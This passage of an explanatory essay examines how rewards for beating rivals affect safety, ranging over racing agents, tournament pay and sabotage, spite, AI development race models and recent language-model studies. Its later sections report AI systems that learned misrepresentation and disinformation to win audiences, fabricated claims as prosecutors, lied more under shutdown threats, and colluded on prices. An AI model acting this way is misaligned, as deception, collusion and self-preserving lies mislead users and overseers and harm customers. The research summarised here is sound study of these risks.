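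Self-play has its own weakness because agents learn to depend on each other. In the junction tests, the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one of the 63 cases. The vehicles had learned to avoid copies of themselves without following the rule human drivers use. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on others' cooperation, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

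The Tartu vehicles also had different penalty weights for collisions, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Vehicles with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% if the weight had made no difference. Once one vehicle had a very low weight, the other vehicle's weight hardly affected the risk of a collision, so a careful vehicle evidently can't fully make up for a careless one.

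### Same rivals, different rewards

The Gran Turismo 7 experiments described earlier, from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, come closer to isolating the effect of the competitive reward because they varied only the weights for overtaking and collisions. The researchers then picked the most aggressive or the most timid of the policies saved during training. The counts below are averages for a three-lap race.

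| Overtaking weight | Collision penalty | Policies picked for | Collisions | Times off track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | About 0 | Aggression | 24.1 | 7.9 |
| 1.4 | About 0 | Aggression | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Aggression | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Timidity | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | Timidity | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 2.4 | Timidity | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Training against rivals clearly doesn't guarantee safety, since these agents had anywhere from 1 to 24 collisions a race.

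With almost no collision penalty, raising the overtaking weight from 1.4 to 2.7 doubled how often the agents left the track. They also collided more often, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that a stronger competitive reward increases some risks when little restrains the agent.

The two groups with equal weights of 0.5 had the same reward, but the policies picked for aggression had twice as many collisions as those picked for timidity. How people choose among trained policies can matter a great deal, as it did with the drones that won by never yielding.

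### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether the drones' competitive reward makes them safer or more dangerous. To find out, researchers could train four groups of drones in the same league, with the same observations and the same reward for their own progress.

| | With safety penalties | Without safety penalties |
|---|---|---|
| With rank reward | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Without rank reward | Group 3 | Group 4 |

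They would then race every group against opponents that none of them had met, and count collisions as well as completed gates. If group 4 crashed about as rarely as group 1, experience with varied opponents would be enough to explain the improvement. If group 2 crashed more than group 4, the rank reward would be adding a risk of crashing that the penalties normally mask.

The rank reward is so small that removing it might change little, so the researchers should also test larger values. They could also add a group that is rewarded for the difference in progress between rivals instead of for each drone's own progress. Even without safety penalties, a drone in group 2 or 4 would lose about 19 metres' worth of future progress in a crash. In the added group, that loss would cancel out if two equally fast drones crashed together.

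## Relative rewards in workplaces, markets and AI development

Employers also reward people for outperforming each other. When a company promotes one of two managers, each manager's chances depend on how their results compare, much as a racing car's reward depends on its lead. Economists have studied this kind of pay since the early 1980s and have found good reasons to use it, but also reasons to expect employees to sabotage each other.

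### Paying workers by rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared paying workers per unit produced with running a contest between two workers. In their model, a worker's effort sets their average output, and luck moves their actual output above or below it. The worker who produces more gets a prize W_1 and the other gets W_2, however close their outputs are, so this is a win-or-lose reward.

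Effort pays in the contest only by raising the chance of winning. Let g be the increase in that chance from one more unit of output when the workers are level. Each worker then adds effort until

C′(q) = (W_1 − W_2)·g,

where q is the worker's average output and C′(q) is the cost of the last unit. If each unit sells for V, the efficient output is the one at which C′(q) = V. The employer gets it by setting the difference between the prizes to V/g.

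Suppose a unit sells for $10, an average output of q units costs a worker q²/20 dollars in effort, and luck has a standard deviation of 50 units. The efficient output is 100 units, where the last unit costs $10 in effort. With normally distributed luck, an extra unit raises the chance of winning by 0.56 percentage points, so the prizes should differ by about $1,772. The winner gets $1,886 and the loser $114, for an average of $1,000, which is also what 100 units sell for. Paying $10 a unit would produce the same effort and the same average pay.

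The contest works only if luck matters enough. If luck has a standard deviation of 20 units, the same formula sets the loser's prize at $646. A worker who competes earns $500 on average after the cost of effort, so the worker would do better to make no effort and collect the loser's prize.

If the two schemes produce the same effort, an employer might choose the contest because it is often easier to see who did better than to measure what each person produced. Lazear and Rosen use contests to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not suddenly tripled. The president's salary is partly a prize that motivates the people below.

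A contest also filters out shocks that affect everyone equally. Suppose the state of the economy moves both workers' outputs by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 80 units. Each worker's output then has a standard deviation of 94 units, but the difference between their outputs has a standard deviation of only 71. Workers who dislike risk may therefore prefer the contest.

This is the same subtraction that keeps a shared crash from affecting a racing car's reward. It is useful when the workers couldn't have prevented the loss and harmful when they could. If both neglect a machine they share and each loses 20 units of output, their pay doesn't change. Output corresponds to the car's progress, and maintaining the machine corresponds to keeping a safety margin, which the reward leaves out.

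### Sabotage at work

In 1989 Lazear extended the model to let workers damage each other's output, the workplace version of blocking. Destroying one unit of a rival's output raises the chance of winning as much as producing one more unit. In the example above, the prizes make producing an extra unit worth $10 to a worker, so destroying a rival's unit is also worth $10.

Suppose destroying h units costs the saboteur h²/4 dollars in effort. Each worker then destroys 20 units, and output falls to 80 units per worker, worth $800. The effort of producing and destroying costs each worker $600, which leaves $200 per worker, compared with $500 without sabotage.

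Making the prizes more equal weakens the incentives both to work and to sabotage. If the difference between the prizes is two thirds of the original, each worker produces 67 units and destroys 13, which leaves $267. Lazear argued for this reason that fairly equal pay can be efficient. Paying by the unit would still leave $500 because nobody would gain from sabotage. The contest therefore makes sense only if output is hard to measure or shared shocks are large.

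*Sabotage in Tournaments* tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment with groups of one employer and three workers. The employer offered one winner's prize and two equal losers' prizes. The workers then simultaneously chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Effort and sabotage both cost them money. The employer's earnings rose with total output and fell with wages.

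Larger differences between the prizes led to more effort and more sabotage, as Lazear predicted. People sabotaged less when the experimenters called it "sabotage". Letting the group communicate also helped, if they agreed on equal prizes and higher output. The experiment offered sabotage as an ordinary option with a known price, so it is better evidence that unequal prizes encourage sabotage than that sabotage is common in offices. The effect of the label suggests that norms restrain people in a way that no term in a planner's reward restrains the planner.

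### Spite in small populations

The economist Mark Schaffer showed in 1988 that natural selection in a small population can favour spite, meaning behaviour that harms both another and oneself. A strategy spreads if it does better than the others around it, so selection depends on relative success even if nobody is trying to win.

Suppose an animal gives up 1 unit of food to destroy 4 units belonging to another. In a population of n, the average for the other animals falls by 4/(n − 1) units.

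| Population | Cost to the spiteful animal | Average loss to the others | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Spite stops being advantageous in larger populations because most of the benefit goes to bystanders, just as delaying one of many racing cars mostly helps the rest of the field. Food corresponds to progress in the race, and destroying food corresponds to blocking. Selection between these animals doesn't depend on the total amount of food, so it doesn't penalize reducing that total.

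Firms that copy their most profitable competitor create a similar kind of selection. Suppose two firms sell the same good, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each maximises its own profit, each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If one then expands to 40 units, the price falls to 30, and that firm earns 800 while its rival earns 600.

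A firm that cares only about its own profit wouldn't expand, but one rewarded for its lead would, and a firm that copies whoever earned more would follow. Expansion continues until the price falls to 10 and neither firm makes a profit. With ten firms, ordinary profit-seeking already brings the price down to about 18, so relative rewards have less effect.

Buyers benefit from this spite because they pay 10 instead of 40. No customers benefit when racing cars block each other, so a result about blocking on a track doesn't show that relative rewards are bad in a market.

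### A race between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and M. Each team then chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precaution finishes first, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

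A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have M = 1 and e = 1, neither knows any team's capability, and both choose a precaution of 0.5. If one team drops to 0.49, its chance of finishing first rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth about 0.5 on average, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its project is one percentage point more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss balance, so both teams choosing 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium, with a 50% risk of disaster.

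Both teams would do better if both took full precaution. Each would still finish first half the time and would score 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 in the equilibrium. When both teams cut precaution to go faster, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both are left with the added danger.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for M = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
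|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually increase the risk. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so a team that cuts precaution is less likely to suffer the consequences. The effect can reverse when capability matters much more than precaution and each team knows only its own capability. With M = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

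Information increases the risk because it lets teams adjust their precaution to their position. If everyone knows all capabilities and e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can be sure of staying ahead only if its precaution is 0.2 or less. If it took more, the second team could cut its own precaution, overtake the leader and still have some chance of success. The risk is therefore highest when the teams' capabilities are close.

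In this model, capability minus precaution corresponds to progress, and precaution is the safety margin. Teams have some reason to keep a margin, because a careless winner may fail, but the winner doesn't bear the harm to everyone else. Teams can't slow each other down, so the model has no blocking.

A pure difference reward would be harsher than any case Armstrong and colleagues consider, since they stop at e = 1. If a team scored 1 for its own success, −1 for a rival's and 0 for a disaster, e would be 2. The team would then prefer a disaster to losing, like a leading car that would rather crash than be passed.

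### Later race models

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the result about information. Countries that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that one is far ahead, which makes them compete less, or that they are close, which makes the race more dangerous. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

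Other models let teams make repeated choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams take many development steps, and a team that ignores safety avoids the cost of precautions and moves faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same kind of race, with a fixed market benefit that teams share in proportion to their speed. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, a team that skips them alone gets 60% of the benefit. If both teams skip them, each gets half, the same as if neither had, but a disaster is more likely.

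The models differ on whether a large enough danger would stop the race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players may race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

If a team's rival would cause the same disaster anyway, the loss is the same whatever the team does, so it doesn't affect the team's choice, just as a fixed forecast of the rival's progress wouldn't. If slowing down makes the disaster less likely, a team that cares about its own survival has a reason to slow down, but a team rewarded only for its lead still doesn't.

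The original model is weak in that teams choose precaution once, as a simple trade against speed, when safety also takes time and research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and encourages developers to move people and AI labour into capabilities work. A team that decided to be careful late in the race might then find that nobody had developed the safety methods it needed.

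One proposed remedy is for the winner to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the Armstrong model to study a commitment by firms to give away part of any extraordinary profits. If rivals benefit from the winner's success, losing is less bad for them, which has much the same effect as lowering e.

### Language models competing for audiences

These race models rely on assumptions about what developers would do. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained language models to win over audiences and measured how the models changed. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about news stories.

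For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of them preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. A separate AI model checked the test messages for harmful content.

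The table gives results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50. The other columns give the share of messages with harmful content before and after training.

| Task and harmful content | Qwen gain | Qwen, before and after | Llama gain | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
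| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

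The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it is. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, or about three more posts in a hundred. Its misrepresentation rose by 39.6%, or about four more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different training methods. Its election figures pair one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

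The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Audience votes correspond to progress in this experiment. The votes didn't reward truthfulness, because the audience saw only the messages and couldn't look up the facts. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to blocking, since both messages came from the same model and neither could interfere with the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show that having a rival caused the deception.

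Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a larger effect without a rival. Their models played prosecutors in historical London trials and earned reward for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, the models made more than six fabricated claims per trial, up from about one.

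A penalty for each type of dishonest or coercive tactic cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but it also made training less effective. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by 27%, compared with roughly 75% without the penalty. Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they still used just as many of these tactics.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied contests with an actual opponent. Two AI agents bid for a contract, saw the result, and revised their own strategy instructions. In the version that allowed deception, revising raised one model's win rate from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive. The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the agents revised their instructions only once, which is too few rounds to show stability. The agents were also deceptive from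 the start, making at least one false claim in 84% or more of single-round contests even without permission to deceive.

Some models lie much more often when threatened with shutdown than when told they can lose. In *Lying to Win* (2026), defining what counted as losing a game raised deception from zero to at most 1.3%. A shutdown threat raised it to 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 42% for Qwen-3-235B, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), models called 88% of 92 memes harmful when judging them on their own, but acknowledged harm for only 53% in a simulated market under survival pressure. Both studies used a threat to survival, which is different from a reward for being ahead.

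### When everyone can gain or lose

The prize in a race is fixed, because only one car can finish first however fast they all go. Firms and AI laboratories, by contrast, can all gain from a growing market, or all lose from a price war or an accident.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied AI agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. Each agent was scored on its own profit, with no reward for a rival's loss. The twelve models that had also run a business alone earned an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 against competitors, and nine of them did worse with competition. The agents' combined profits fell, unlike in a race, where one car's lost place is another's gain.

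The agents also exchanged 2,583 emails, of which the researchers classified 12.6% as misaligned. About two thirds of these contained false claims, many perhaps through carelessness, since few of the agents' recorded reasoning summaries showed an intent to mislead. Another fifth involved collusion. For example, one agent proposed that rivals charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. This kind of cooperation takes money from customers, unlike cooperation between two cars at a junction, which gets both through sooner. The study doesn't measure whether the same models were more honest when they ran a business alone.

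A laboratory rewarded only for its lead would ignore any gain or loss it shared equally with its rival. Real laboratories also care about revenue, reputation and survival, so the results from the track apply to them more closely when being first brings most of the reward. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to measure how much the lead matters to laboratories by separating the pressure of the contest from the effects of discounting the future and ignoring the risk to others.
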